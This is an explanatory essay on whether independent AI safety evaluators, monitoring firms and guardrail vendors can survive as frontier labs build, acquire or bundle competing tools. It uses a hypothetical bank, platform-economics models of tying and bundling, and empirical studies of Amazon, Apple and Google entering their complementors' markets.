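# Can independent AI safety tools survive when frontier labs build, buy and bundle their own?

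## What are independent safety tools, and how could a lab absorb them?

Independent AI safety tools are products and services that outside firms and nonprofits use to test AI models, monitor them in operation, or block some of their inputs and outputs. These organizations are separate from the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The labs have begun to make similar tools, buy firms that make them, and set the terms on which outsiders may examine a model before its release. Whether independent tools can survive is partly a business question and partly a question of whom to trust about a model's safety.

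A bank wants to put a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to read and produce text, to take actions as well as answer questions. This one looks up balances, explains fees and can freeze a lost card. Before choosing the model, the bank's risk department reads published reports by outside organisations that have tested it for dangerous abilities, which the bank can't do itself. The bank then rents the model from a frontier lab and sends it each customer's message through the lab's application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program call on another. Before launch, the bank's engineers attack the agent with an outside company's red-teaming tool, software that deliberately tries to provoke failures. Once the agent is live, every message passes through a filter from a second outside company.

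This bank is invented, but real ones do much the same. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project in which the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications. The accountancy firm PwC tested an internal question-and-answer chatbot at the bank UOB. At Standard Chartered it tested a program that drafts emails from relationship managers to wealthy clients, where the worry was that a draft might break the rules on investment advice. Those tests measured how often a draft invented or contradicted facts, and how much drafts written from the same inputs differed.

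### Evaluation, monitoring and guardrails

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for closer outside scrutiny of the labs, defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. It reserves "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic examination that assures others that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. An evaluation can cover the bank's whole application or only the lab's model, and the two kinds have different buyers and need different access.

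Standard Chartered buys the evaluation of its application, and its own engineers and compliance staff use the result. Such testing needs little help from a lab. With Promptfoo, a widely used tool of this kind, a team writes down its prompts, the outputs it expects and the criteria for judging them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). The software then runs the prompts through one or more models, using their public interface, and scores the answers by fixed rules or with an automated grader. Running the same file again after an update shows what has changed. Testing the whole application also catches faults that a test of the model alone would miss. The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes a layer in Standard Chartered's application that feeds the model client details, market commentary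 and each client's appetite for risk. A sound model could still write a bad email if that layer gave it the wrong record.

Third-party evaluation of the model itself means testing by an organisation that the lab does not own. The bank uses the results but seldom pays for them, and often the lab does instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline it. Philanthropists fund some of the rest, though Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes that money as unpredictable and too little for an industry of any size. Insurers, investors and governments read the same reports as the bank. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a joint text from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,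 Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

These evaluators may need far more than the public interface. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the internals fully and lets the evaluator retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. If evaluators can test only the public product, its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the rate of queries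 may leave too few results for sound statistics. Evaluators also need enough time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Monitoring means recording and checking what a model or agent does while it is in use. At the bank, software logs every message, every account the agent opened and every action it took, and flags anything unusual. The bank buys the monitoring, its operations staff use it daily, and its regulator may ask for the log after something goes wrong. A monitoring firm needs these internal records, and who holds them depends on where the agent runs. If the bank runs the agent on its own servers, it can give the log to any firm. If the agent runs on a lab's platform, the lab's software produces the log. OpenAI's Frontier, a product for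 building and managing agents in businesses, comes with built-in monitoring and "detailed logs", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents*. Outsiders cannot monitor models that a lab uses only internally unless the lab agrees.

A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a rule. It can run at several points in a single exchange. In OpenAI's documentation for its own guardrail software, some checks run before the model receives the message, for instance to mask personal data. Others run while the model is working, to catch jailbreaks (wording meant to get around the model's restrictions), and a last set checks the finished answer. A customer such as a bank buys the guardrail, and its application acts on each result immediately, usually with no person involved. An outside supplier needs to see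 only the text going in and coming out, not the model's internals. Lakera, a Zurich company, sold a guardrail that inspected inputs, outputs and the documents an application fetches along the way, according to Check Point, which bought the company.

So if the lab did no more than sell its model on ordinary terms, the bank could keep using its red-teaming tool and filter, but the organisations that examine the model before its release could no longer do so.

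### The lab as a platform owner

In research on digital markets, a platform owner is a company that controls a product on which others build, such as an operating system, app store or cloud. A complementor is a firm whose product works with, and depends on, a platform it does not own. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) gives Netscape as an example. Netscape made a web browser for Microsoft's Windows, and Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, destroyed it.

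A platform owner that starts to compete with the companies selling products on its platform has advantages that an ordinary rival lacks. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) lists several: the owner can promote its own product as it pleases, see its rivals' prices and customers, change the technical requirements they have to meet, and charge them a fee that it does not pay itself, such as the 30% that Apple has taken from apps' revenues.

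A lab partly resembles such an owner. The bank's agent is built on the lab's model, and the red-teaming tool and the filter are worth buying only because the agent exists. The lab also writes the interface that both have to work with, and can change it. But Zhu and Liu's platform owners control access to the end users, so a complementor must reach an agreement with them before it can earn anything. A guardrail company can sell directly to the bank without a place in the lab's shop or a commission to the lab, and the lab does not automatically learn who the company's customers are. The resemblance is closer when the bank moves its agent from the plain API to a product like Frontier, where the lab also runs the agent, assigns its permissions and, as Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports, supplies its own guardrails and evaluation tools. An outside supplier then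 has to fit into an environment the lab designed, alongside the lab's own version.

Vertical integration means that a company takes over a stage of supply that other firms used to provide, by building it or buying a supplier. Bundling means selling or giving away a product as part of another, so that the buyer doesn't have to choose it separately. A bank that gets a guardrail with its agent platform has one fewer contract to negotiate and one fewer supplier to vet. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) acknowledges this saving but weighs it against the cost of leaving later, once a customer has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models the trade-off formally for a model developer that merges with a firm deploying its model. The merged firm no longer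 charges itself a licence fee, so it earns a higher return on effort spent adapting the model. But if it must always use its own model, it cannot gain by switching to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing platforms at once, has the opposite effect. A bank that runs models from three labs multi-homes, and so does a testing tool that works with all three. Customers seem to want this. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches centralized agent platform*, Tatyana Mamut, chief executive of the agent-monitoring company Wayfound, says businesses do not want to be tied to one supplier while their AI plans keep changing. Mamut has a commercial interest in this view because Wayfound sells to such businesses, but her reasoning seems plausible.

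### Build, buy, or control access

A lab can absorb an independent tool by building a rival to it. OpenAI publishes a guardrail library that developers install by replacing the code that normally calls the model with a guarded version, which runs checks on every call. This is a very small change for the bank's engineers, so the outside filter now has to be enough better to justify a separate purchase. The lab may not intend to harm the supplier. *Friends or foes?* (Zhu, 2019), a survey of studies of platform owners that began competing with companies making products for their platforms, found motives beyond capturing those companies' profits.

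A lab can also buy the supplier. OpenAI did this with Promptfoo and plans to make its testing "a native part of the Frontier platform" (OpenAI, 2026), so the purchase leads directly to bundling. But the larger company that buys a supplier may not be a lab. *The entry-deterring effects of synergies in complementor acquisitions* (2024) points out that complementors, the companies whose products add to a platform, buy one another much more often than platform owners buy them.

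Or the lab can leave the supplier alone but control the access its work depends on. There are parallels on older platforms, such as Apple, which Zhu and Liu mention has sometimes rejected apps that competed with its current or planned products. A lab can control evaluators of unreleased models through contracts. Excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements require outside assessors to submit any publication for review and get written approval before it appears. They also class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions, so OpenAI has the most control before release, when a bad result could still delay the product. OpenAI's stated purpose is to protect confidential information and check facts, and several assessors have published reports after such a review. Some contracts give a lab a narrower redaction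 right, which lets it remove particular information from a report before publication. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the lab with some of the access its employees have, depends on the lab most.

A product launch or press release shows when a lab has built or bought a safety tool, but a lab's control over an evaluator's access may leave no visible sign, because the evaluator keeps its name, staff and owners.

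### Survival and independence

It therefore helps to ask two separate questions about any supplier of safety tools. The first is whether it survives commercially as a separate business. The second is whether its judgement is independent, which depends on who owns it, who pays it, who grants it access and who decides what it publishes.

Brundage and colleagues would bar individual auditors from holding a direct financial stake in a company they assess, and would have audit firms avoid relying on any one client for a large part of their revenue. Other professions often set that threshold at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a specialist firm might struggle to stay below it because there are so few frontier labs to audit. They also want payment that does not depend on the result, a condition OpenAI says it meets. They consider this insufficient, because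 an auditor may still suspect that future contracts or access depend on a favourable report. They find that labs mostly settle access and publication in individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published.

Lakera did not survive as a separate business, but it stayed independent of the frontier labs. Check Point (2025), an established cybersecurity company, announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera, and *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* confirms that the sale went through. Because Check Point is not a frontier lab, our bank can still buy the guardrail from a company with no frontier model of its own to defend. Check Point does have other commercial interests, above all in selling the bank the rest of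 its security range.

Scale AI is the opposite case. The company prepares training data for AI developers and tests their models. It founded a laboratory for safety and evaluation in 2023 and released a testing platform, Scale Evaluation, in April 2025. Two months later Meta, which competes with Scale's other customers in developing models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired away its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported. Scale survived as a standalone company in which Meta's shares carry no votes, and it expanded its research on evaluation in March 2026, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Scale AI*. But a bank that reads Scale's comparison of Meta's model with a rival's now has to wonder whether it is impartial, even without any sign that Meta has interfered. OpenAI's departure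 as a customer is only weak evidence of such doubts, because a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had begun to wind down its work with Scale before the deal, in search of more specialised data.

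## When does it pay a platform owner to replace the firms that build on it?

Building a guardrail costs a lab money, and its customers can already get one elsewhere. Since the 1950s, economists have argued about why a company that dominates one product would want to take over another that customers use with it. A group associated with the University of Chicago concluded that such a company could not raise its profit simply by monopolising the second product. Most of a lab's reasons for replacing an outside tool are exceptions to that argument.

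### The single-monopoly-profit argument

Suppose the same bank values a model and a guardrail together at 100, and either one alone at nothing. Several companies sell equally good guardrails at their cost of 10. For simplicity, running the model costs the lab nothing. After paying 10 for a guardrail, the bank will pay up to 90 for the model, so the lab charges 90.

The lab now makes its own guardrail, also at a cost of 10, and sells the two only as a bundle. The bank still won't pay more than 100. The lab receives 100, spends 10 and keeps 90, the same as before. Raising the guardrail's share of the bill from 10 to 40 doesn't increase the lab's profit, because the model's share must fall to 60. The lab was already earning its full monopoly profit through the price of the model.

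The legal scholar Richard Posner made the same point in 1976 with computers and punch cards, in a passage that *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes. In his example, a customer will pay a dollar for a unit of computation that takes one second of machine time and ten cards. If cards sell for a cent each on the open market, the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If the owner makes customers buy its own cards at ten cents each, the ten cards cost the whole dollar, and it has to give the machine time away.

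Farrell and Weiser's *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (2002) illustrates the argument with a games console. The games add $100 to the console's value to each buyer if independent studios compete to make them, but only $70 if one company controls them all. An owner that took over the games and earned $20 per customer from them would have to cut the console's price by $30, so it would lose $10 per customer. If it could instead join the competition and raise the value of the games to $105, it would gain. On this reasoning, an owner integrates when that improves the whole product and otherwise leaves the work to others, so regulators have no reason to interfere. Many owners do let outsiders in. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists faster innovation and greater specialisation among the benefits.

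But Farrell and Weiser describe eight exceptions. Several of them don't arise in the bank example because guardrail makers there earn no profit worth taking, the bank has no other model to use, and the bank trusts the lab's guardrail as much as any other.

### A guardrail maker with a profit worth taking

Suppose that one outside guardrail is the best. The bank values the lab's model at 100 with that guardrail and at 80 with the next best, and each guardrail costs 10 to supply. The leading maker can charge 30, since at that price the bank does as well as it would with the runner-up at 10. That leaves 70 for the model. If the lab builds a guardrail equal to the best one, it can sell the bundle for 100 and keep 90 after the supply cost. Entry therefore earns the lab an extra 20 per customer, before development costs.

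The lab's guardrail doesn't have to be that good. *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) analyses a market in which one company controls an essential component and can also make its own version of a second, in competition with independent suppliers. By the same reasoning, if the lab's version brings the value of the bank's pair to 95 and the lab offers it at cost, the leading maker has to cut its price from 30 to 15 to keep the bank, and the lab can raise the price of the model from 70 to 85. The bank keeps buying the outside guardrail, and the lab may never sell its own.

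Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. In a price squeeze, the lab would sell its version below cost, at a little over 5. The outside maker would then have to cut its price to a little over 10, which barely covers its own cost, and the lab could charge almost 90 for the model. A lab that controls a connection the guardrail needs could also require the outside maker to charge a low price in return for access. Farrell and Katz call this an exclusionary squeeze.

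In these cases the lab profits from a better outside guardrail through the price of its model, so it doesn't want the outside maker to disappear, and the damage is to research. Farrell and Katz give an example in which two suppliers each choose how much to spend on trying for an improvement, and each increase in the chance of success costs more than the last. With the cost parameter set at one half, two independent suppliers each choose a one-in-three chance of success. If the platform owner takes over one of them, it raises that supplier's chance to one half, because it profits from an improvement even when its rival has made the same one. The remaining independent cuts its own chance to one quarter. If a successful improvement is worth 1, the combined earnings of the owner and the supplier it took over rise from 0.22 to 0.25, but the total gain after research costs falls from 0.33 to 0.31.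 That loss is small, and the direction of the effect depends on the assumptions. When customers differ in what they will pay, the owner may do too little research instead of too much.

A lab's built-in guardrail can harm outside suppliers even if nobody uses it, so low use would not prove that it had left them unharmed. Carlton, Gans and Waldman (2007), in *Why Tie A Product Consumers Do Not Use?*, show that a platform owner sometimes profits from including a product even when its customers use a rival's instead, because including it improves the owner's position when the two companies set their prices.

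### What customers gain from integration

Removing an outside supplier's profit can also help customers. In 1838 the economist Augustin Cournot showed that two monopolists whose products are used together charge more in total, and earn less, than one monopolist selling both. The bank pays 100 whoever receives the money, so showing this effect requires a different example. Suppose the lab has a hundred potential customers, who value a model with a guardrail at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the lab and a guardrail monopolist set their prices separately, the model costs 30, the guardrail costs 40, and 30 customers buy both. A lab that owned both would charge 55 for the pair and sell it to 45 customers. Fifteen more businesses would have a model with a guardrail, every buyer would pay less, and the combined profit would rise from 1,800 to 2,025. These gains don't arise if guardrail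 makers already sell at cost, because only the lab then adds a mark-up.

A lab can also gain from a better technical fit between its model and guardrail. Farrell and Weiser point out that companies find it hard to innovate quickly when an improvement means changing an interface that many others rely on. A lab could update its model and guardrail on the same day, or let the guardrail use signals from inside the model that the lab doesn't share with outsiders. If that made the pair worth 105, the lab would keep 95 instead of 90, and the outside suppliers would have lost to a better product.

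A filter that is on by default also protects the users of businesses that may never choose one. The bank has a risk department, but a dental practice that puts a chatbot on its website probably doesn't. The lab can provide this protection without shutting out other suppliers, as long as customers can replace its filter with another.

### A guardrail that makes it easy to leave

So far the bank has had no alternative to the lab's model. Suppose a rival lab now offers an equally good one for 60. If the bank uses a neutral guardrail that works with both models, its rules and tests carry over and switching costs it nothing, so the lab can charge no more than 60. If the bank had instead built its agent around the lab's own guardrail, switching would mean rewriting the rules and repeating the tests, at a cost of perhaps 25, so the lab could charge 85. With 10 for the guardrail, the bank would pay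 95, which is still less than the pair is worth to it. The lab makes no profit on the guardrail itself, but owning it lets the lab charge 25 more for the model.

A bank that foresaw the price rise would refuse the bundle. Suppose the lab charges 60 for the model in the first year and includes its guardrail free, then charges 95 for the bundle in the second. Over two years the bank pays 155, against 140 with the neutral guardrail, and the lab keeps 135 instead of 120. The plan works if the bank considers only the 10 it saves in the first year, or if the lab makes the neutral guardrail hard to use with its model.

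Economists call that last possibility tying, which means refusing to sell one product without the other. Whinston proves that if customers can't use the complement without the owner's product, the owner never gains by tying to drive out a rival. It could do at least as well by selling the two separately, and a better rival complement only increases demand for the owner's product. This result doesn't hold when customers have an inferior alternative to the owner's product, or when the complement has other uses. A guardrail that works with several labs' models fits the second exception, because customers can use it without any one lab's model.

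In Whinston's models, an owner that has committed to selling only a bundle earns nothing from its main product unless it also sells the complement, so it prices the bundle aggressively and takes sales from the outside supplier. This can force a supplier with high fixed costs to close. Suppose a guardrail company earns a margin of 20 from each of 100 customers, or 2,000 in total, and has fixed costs of 1,500. If one lab's bundle takes 40 of those customers, the other 60 bring in only 1,200, which doesn't cover the fixed costs. The company closes, and customers of the other labs lose their guardrail too. Whinston finds that the overall effect of such an exit on customers is uncertain, although in his models it often raises every price.

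The maker of a complement can also threaten the platform itself. Developers could write programs for Netscape's browser instead of for Windows, and Farrell and Weiser describe how this might in time have let other operating systems compete. In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, Carlton and Waldman (2002) model an owner that ties its products to prevent this. Keeping a rival out of the complementary market today weakens its reason to enter the platform market later. Waldman, in an outline for the US Justice Department, describes the model as in some sense a formal version of the department's own argument in the Netscape case. A neutral guardrail poses a similar but more immediate threat to a lab, because the rival models already exist.

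Even an owner whose product is essential may gain from tying if customers keep the complement for years. Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, show that whoever sells the complement first is well placed to sell the upgrades, and that the owner can't collect all of the upgrade revenue upfront through the price of its main product. Switching costs strengthen the motive to tie. The result holds only if customers can't add a rival's product to the bundle; if they can, tying achieves no more than giving the complement away.

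An owner can also interfere with the connection between the products. Gilbert and Riordan find that an owner may shut out a more efficient rival by degrading the rival's product, or merely by threatening to, if it earns too little from supplying its essential component to others. They don't recommend a simple ban, because in their model a ban could make society better or worse off. Zhu gives the example of Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to Twitter followers, which vanished after Twitter bought its competitor Periscope and cut off Meerkat's access to data on who was connected to whom.

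Competition between labs protects the bank from high model prices, but it may also make these tactics more attractive to the labs. Farrell and Weiser explain why using the example of AT&T, the American telephone company. Regulators limited what it could charge for local service, so it could not profit by raising that price when telephones got cheaper, and it rented out its own telephones at inflated rates. A rival's price of 60 puts a similar limit on a lab. If an outside company improves its neutral guardrail, the bank benefits, but the lab still can't charge more than 60.

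### Bundling as a way into another market

Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2007), in *Platform Envelopment*, examine bundling as a way to enter a market that another company dominates. They define envelopment as adding the other company's function to one's own platform and using the customers the two share. In 1998, RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming-media software. Microsoft built a media player into Windows and the matching server software into its server system, at no extra charge. Its software was not much better than RealNetworks', but most customers already had Windows, and RealNetworks rapidly lost ground.

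Their simplest model shows why cutting prices is a poor defence. How much a customer values one product is unrelated to how much they value the other, and both sets of values are evenly spread. A different monopolist sells each product to half of the customers. If one monopolist adds its own version of the other's product and sells only the bundle, the other is left with a quarter of all customers. Customers who want the bundler's main product have to take the second product with it, so they have little reason to buy another version.

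Eisenmann and colleagues expect an attack on a complement to work best when the two companies' customers largely overlap. A lab would thus do the most damage to a guardrail supplier whose customers nearly all use that lab's model. They also note that a target may deter the attack if it can offer a matching bundle, which a large security company might be able to do but a small guardrail company can't. Some targets in their 42 cases kept their positions, including PayPal after Google launched a payment service and the security company Symantec after Microsoft added a malware removal tool to Windows. The researchers chose the cases to develop their theory, so they can't show how often such attacks succeed.

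### Customers who trust an outsider more

The original example had no rival model, and competing guardrails sold for 10. This time, the bank suspects that the lab will be slow to admit faults in its own model, so it values a bundle with the lab's guardrail at 92 instead of 100. The lab collects 92, spends 10 on the guardrail and keeps 82. It would have kept 90 by leaving the guardrail to others, so replacing them costs it 8 per customer.

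Here the Chicago argument favours the outsiders, since the lab earns most from the arrangement its customers value most. Farrell and Weiser describe companies that gave up a business to be trusted. Palm, which made handheld computers, separated its operating system from its hardware. Commentators thought this would reassure the competing device makers that licensed the system. AT&T sold off its equipment maker, Lucent, perhaps because Lucent's customers included AT&T's competitors. An owner can also make promises while staying in the market, but outsiders have reason to doubt them. Intel carefully managed its relations with companies whose products worked with its processors, yet the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of demanding licences to their inventions on terms favourable to Intel. Farrell and Weiser suggest that staying out of the market altogether may be the most credible promise.

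Distrust of the lab's bundle protects an outside guardrail vendor only if the vendor charges less than 18. If it charges 30, the lab keeps 70 by staying out and 82 by selling the bundle, so it enters. Switching costs can also outweigh distrust. If a rival model is priced at 60 and leaving the lab costs the bank 25, the lab could sell its less trusted bundle for 87 and keep 77, compared with 60 when the bank uses a neutral guardrail.

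The figure of 8 is invented, and the real discount probably varies widely between tools. A bank can test a guardrail on its own examples, whoever made it. It can't repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model, so it has to rely much more on the evaluator's independence. The discount also affects a lab only through what customers will pay. If a weak check mainly endangers people who are not customers, a lab may lose very little by owning it.

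Companies do not always act on these calculations either. Farrell and Weiser report that managers often find it unnatural to help outsiders compete with their own divisions, even where the company would profit. Fear of regulation can also have the perverse effect of keeping a platform closed. In one of their examples, an owner can earn 10 per customer by closing its platform, while opening it will turn out to be worth either 5 or 12, with equal probability. If the owner is free to close the platform again, it opens it, closes it if opening proves to be worth only 5, and expects to earn 11. If the law would stop it from closing later, opening is worth only 8.5 on average, so the owner never opens the platform.

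### When an outside supplier should last

An outside supplier will rarely have everything in its favour. A tool that works with several labs' models doesn't depend on any one of them for its income, but it also makes each lab's customers freer to leave, which gives the labs a motive to replace it. With that reservation, the theory suggests that a supplier should last as a separate business if most of these conditions hold:

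- Its product works with several labs' models, and it could cover its fixed costs if one lab's customers all left for a bundle.
- Its customers would pay for the product even if the lab's version were free, because it is better by more than it costs to supply.
- The people who pay for the check care who made it, and their distrust of a lab's version outweighs both the outsider's mark-up and the convenience of a bundle.
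- Customers can turn off the lab's version and connect another, and the lab cannot easily degrade or withdraw the access that the outsider needs.
- The lab has little to fear from customers who can change models easily, for instance because its model is clearly better than its rivals'.
- The lab has committed itself to staying out, or to treating outsiders equally, in a way that would be costly to reverse.

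## What happened to app makers and online sellers when the platform owner became a competitor?

Most of the evidence on what happens to outside sellers and developers when a platform owner starts competing with them comes from Amazon, Apple and Google, because researchers can follow thousands of products on their platforms before and after the owner enters the market. In 2013 Amazon shared its marketplace with more than two million outside sellers. Apple and Google publish their own apps in the stores they run for other developers.

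### Which products Amazon chose to sell

In June 2013, Zhu and Liu recorded 163,853 products on Amazon that only outside sellers offered, in categories such as electronics, toys and sports equipment. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It favoured products that already sold well, cost more and had good reviews. It was also more likely to enter where more outside sellers competed, and doubling their number was associated with 22% higher odds of entry. Amazon was less likely to enter where sellers had to work harder for their sales, which Zhu and Liu measured by counting sellers' answers to customers' questions. Each additional answer per month was associated with about 10% lower odds.

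They then compared each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had left alone. Customers seem to have gained, since the products Amazon entered sold better at about the same price, and shipping cost $1.84 less on average. Outside sellers did worse. More than 40% of them dropped a product between the two dates even when Amazon stayed away, and Amazon's entry raised that share by six percentage points. The 954 affected sellers also cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to unaffected sellers, even though Amazon had entered fewer than two of each seller's products on average.

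Amazon does not choose products at random, which complicates these comparisons. If its buyers picked products whose sales were about to rise, those sales would have risen anyway. Zhu and Liu calculate that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of Amazon choosing a product by at least 30% to explain away their results for products. The figure for sellers is less certain. The data include only one observation before Amazon's entry, so the affected sellers may already have been shrinking. They may also have moved the missing products to eBay.

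Amazon could also enter cheaply, often by ordering the same goods from a supplier. A platform owner has to write its own app to compete with an existing one, so app stores are a closer parallel to safety tools than Amazon is.

### What app developers did

In May 2015 Google released Google Photos, a free app for storing, sorting and editing pictures. It gave no public warning, and until then it had rarely competed with developers on its Android system. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) tracked 6,620 Android apps and compared changes in photography apps with changes in similar apps that Google's entry did not affect. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update, meaning one that added features or content rather than only fixing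 faults. Regressions in the study's 2016 working paper show that this means 9.6 percentage points, a very large increase given that fewer than 2% of the apps had such an update in an average month.

Foerderer and colleagues attribute the increase to the attention Google's launch drew to photography apps in general, which gave other developers more customers and feedback. In the working paper, photography apps gained reviews relative to the comparison group, while their ratings stayed the same. When the researchers accounted for the extra reviews, their estimate of the effect after entry fell from 7.1 percentage points to 4.5, so attention explains roughly a third of the effect. That share may be too high, because a major update can itself prompt reviews. The working paper follows the apps for only three months after the launch, which is too short to show whether the developers earned anything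 from the extra work.

Some developers react before the platform owner starts competing with them. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) found 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 on which Apple began to compete with iPhone developers. Google entered the same area in 84% of these cases, usually after Apple, so Android developers could treat an Apple launch as a sign that Google might be next. Wen and Zhu studied three such launches: a flashlight, a podcast player and Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app.

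The threatened developers cut updates to the affected apps by 5.1%, relative to unaffected developers in the same category, and raised prices by 1.8%. They appear to have been earning what they could before Google entered. They also updated their other apps 4% more and released between 3% and 10% more new ones. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead updated those apps 7.8% more. Wen and Zhu suggest that these developers wanted to be strong competitors if Google stayed out and attractive acquisitions if it came in. They add that less work on apps with near-identical features may harm no one, and they leave open whether the overall effect was good or bad.

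A developer's reaction also depends on whether it publishes on another store. In 2017 Apple built Files, a file manager, into the iPhone's operating system. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi used apps' written descriptions to find the 100 apps in Apple's store most similar to Files. Developers who published only on Apple's store more than doubled their updates to these apps, but they had updated them so rarely before that the increase came to about one extra update per app every ten months. Developers who also published on Google's store were 14% less likely to keep their affected apps available. They shifted their effort to their apps on Google's store, which they updated 83% more often.

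The developers put most of that extra effort into products other than file managers. They updated their file managers less on Google's store, even though Apple had not entered that store. One developer told the researchers that he clearly could not compete with Apple and had stopped investing in the product. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi found no similar reaction when Microsoft and SanDisk entered the same market, so Apple's control of the platform seems to have mattered more than its size.

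*Effects of Platforms' Entry into Own Marketplace* (Jamison, Tecza and Wang, 2023) examined 406,900 apps, 30 launches by Apple and 114 by Google over periods ending in May 2021. It treated every app in the same store category as affected during the month of the launch and the month after. After an Apple launch, other apps in the category had about 7% more downloads worldwide and slightly more updates. About 20 more new apps appeared in the category, compared with a monthly average of 75. Downloads in the United States did not change measurably. Jamison and colleagues suggest that some of the extra downloads came from existing users downloading updates.

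Jamison and colleagues found no measurable change in downloads, updates or the number of new apps after Google launched a competing app. The more popular apps lost about 5% of their active users, though the statistical evidence for that loss is weak. The researchers think users simply switched to Google's app, since developers kept entering the category, but they cannot distinguish this from obstruction by Google with their data. Their results for Apple may be biased because Apple chooses when and where to launch. If it prefers categories that are already growing, some of that growth will look like an effect of the launch.

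### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the owner did | Apps counted as affected | Change in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerderer and colleagues | Google launched Photos | Photography apps in general | Up 9.6 points |
| Wen and Zhu | Google seemed likely to follow Apple | Apps like Apple's in three areas | Down 5.1%, but up 7.8% for developers of popular apps |
| Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi | Apple built in Files | The 100 most similar apps | More than doubled for Apple-only developers, no clear change for others |
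| Jamison and colleagues | Apple and Google made 144 launches | Every app in the category | Slightly up for Apple, no change for Google |

The type of product probably explains the difference better than timing does. Developers can add little to a flashlight app once the phone has a flashlight built in, whereas photography apps can specialise in editing, collages or sharing. Timing could matter because a developer who expects Google to enter may hold back, while one who already faces Google has to respond. But Jamison and colleagues report that Wen and Zhu found fewer updates both after the threat of entry and after actual entry.

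The results also depend on which apps a study counts as affected. An app that adds cartoon ears to a portrait counts as a photography app, but it hardly competes with a service for storing pictures. Suppose that after a launch, ten close rivals lose half their users and a thousand other apps in the category gain 5% more. The average app gains users, so a study of the whole category finds a benefit to developers. Wen and Zhu, like Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, looked for close substitutes and were more likely to find developers pulling back.

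Even among close substitutes, though, the developers who published only on Apple's store released more updates. Updates reflect effort, and developers may put in more effort because they are gaining customers or because they are losing them. In Jamison and colleagues' results for Google, popular apps lost users while the rate of updates stayed the same, so a study that counted only updates would have missed the loss.

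The studies that seem most opposed have consistent findings on developer size. Foerderer and colleagues found that larger and more diversified developers benefited most from the extra attention, and Wen and Zhu found that developers of popular apps worked harder under threat. The average across all developers can therefore depend on how many small ones are in the sample.

All four studies also start from already published apps. Jamison and colleagues included only apps with at least 100,000 lifetime downloads or $100,000 in lifetime revenue, so apps that failed quickly are missing. They also counted new apps, which would reveal some kinds of deterrence, and found none. But app store data do not include founders who gave up an idea before writing any code or could not find an investor.

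### Start-ups that never found funding

Some venture capitalists told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that they avoid investing in companies that compete with the dominant platforms. They call the area around a platform a "kill zone". In theory, though, a large company that buys start-ups should attract more of them, because a sale is one of the main ways founders and investors get their money back. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, quotes the subcommittee's account under the heading of monopoly myths.

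*Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) models how acquisitions by a dominant platform could discourage new companies. In the model, technically minded customers try a new platform first, and learning it thoroughly takes them a lot of time. If they expect the dominant platform to buy the newcomer and absorb its best features, they can wait and get those features without switching. The newcomer then attracts fewer early users, which makes it less appealing to everyone else and reduces what it would be worth alone. That value is the lowest price its owners would accept, so the dominant platform can buy it for less, and investors who foresee this put in less money at the start. A founder's promise never to sell would solve the problem if people believed it, but they have no reason to when selling is more profitable.

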